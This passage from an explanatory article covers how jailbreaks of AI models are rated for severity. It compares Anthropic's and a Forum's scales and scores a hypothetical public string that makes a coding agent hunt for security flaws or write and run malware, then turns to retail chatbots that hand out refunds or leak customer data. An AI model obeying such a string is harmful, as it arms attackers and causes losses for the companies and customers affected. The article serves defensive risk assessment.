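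Both measure gain over the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, before any other tool could, the rating would have been high. A jailbroken model that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

Neither scale has a separate score for how often the jailbreak works, but Anthropic lowers the gain if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert can pick out the good ones. FAR.AI's test doesn't show whether that reduction would apply, because its judge checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks made models less capable, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss disappears as models improve, so defenders shouldn't rely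 on it.

### Rating a string that anyone can paste

Suppose someone posts a universal string on a public message board. Adding it to a request makes a coding agent built on a modest model look for security flaws or write and run malware. Free models that don't refuse requests do both equally well when set up the same way. The string might score as follows on the Forum's four components.

| Component | Score | Reason |
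|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | Free tools already do the same work as well |
| Capability scope | 3 | Finding flaws and writing malware are unrelated tasks |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | A novice pastes the string and the agent does the rest |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | The string is public |

The total is 9 out of 12, which looks alarming. But the zero for gain acts as a ceiling, so the string belongs at the bottom of the scale. The reason is easier to see as a multiplication:

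added harm ≈ number of people who can use the string × what each of them gains from it

Making the string easier to find or use raises only the first number. If the second number is zero, the product of the two is zero no matter how many people have the string.

A score of zero is justified only if the attacker could use the alternatives. Tom's Hardware gives the example of knocking a website offline, which scores zero because people can already buy that service on the black market. But someone who can paste a string may not be able to install an open model and connect it to the right tools. The jailbroken agent gives that person a new capability, which an assessor would miss by comparing the agent only with what experts can do.

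Suppose the same string works on a frontier model and restores abilities that no freely available tool has. The gain becomes 3 and the total 12, although the string hasn't changed. A vendor should therefore rate a string separately for each model, and again when somebody publishes it, since ease of discovery can then jump from 0 to 3 in a day.

### What the scales leave out

Both scales rate the misuse of a model for cyberattacks, not what a company loses when its own assistant gives away data or obeys a stranger. A string that wins a $50 refund offers no cyber capability, so its gain is zero. The Forum says a jailbreak with zero gain can still be harmful, but that other security practices should deal with it. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the jailbreak technique.

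The retailer therefore needs a rating of its own, which it can base on its test results. For refunds, a simple estimate is

loss per hour = attempts per hour × success rate × loss per success

If attackers filled all 400 conversations an hour and a string worked 2% of the time, the retailer would lose 400 × 0.02 × $50 = $400 an hour, compared with $20,000 for a string that always worked. The Forum's capability gain would be zero in both cases.

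Leaked data has no refund value to multiply, so for that part of the rating the retailer can record how many customers' details one successful message could reveal, how sensitive those details are, and how long it would take someone to notice the leak.
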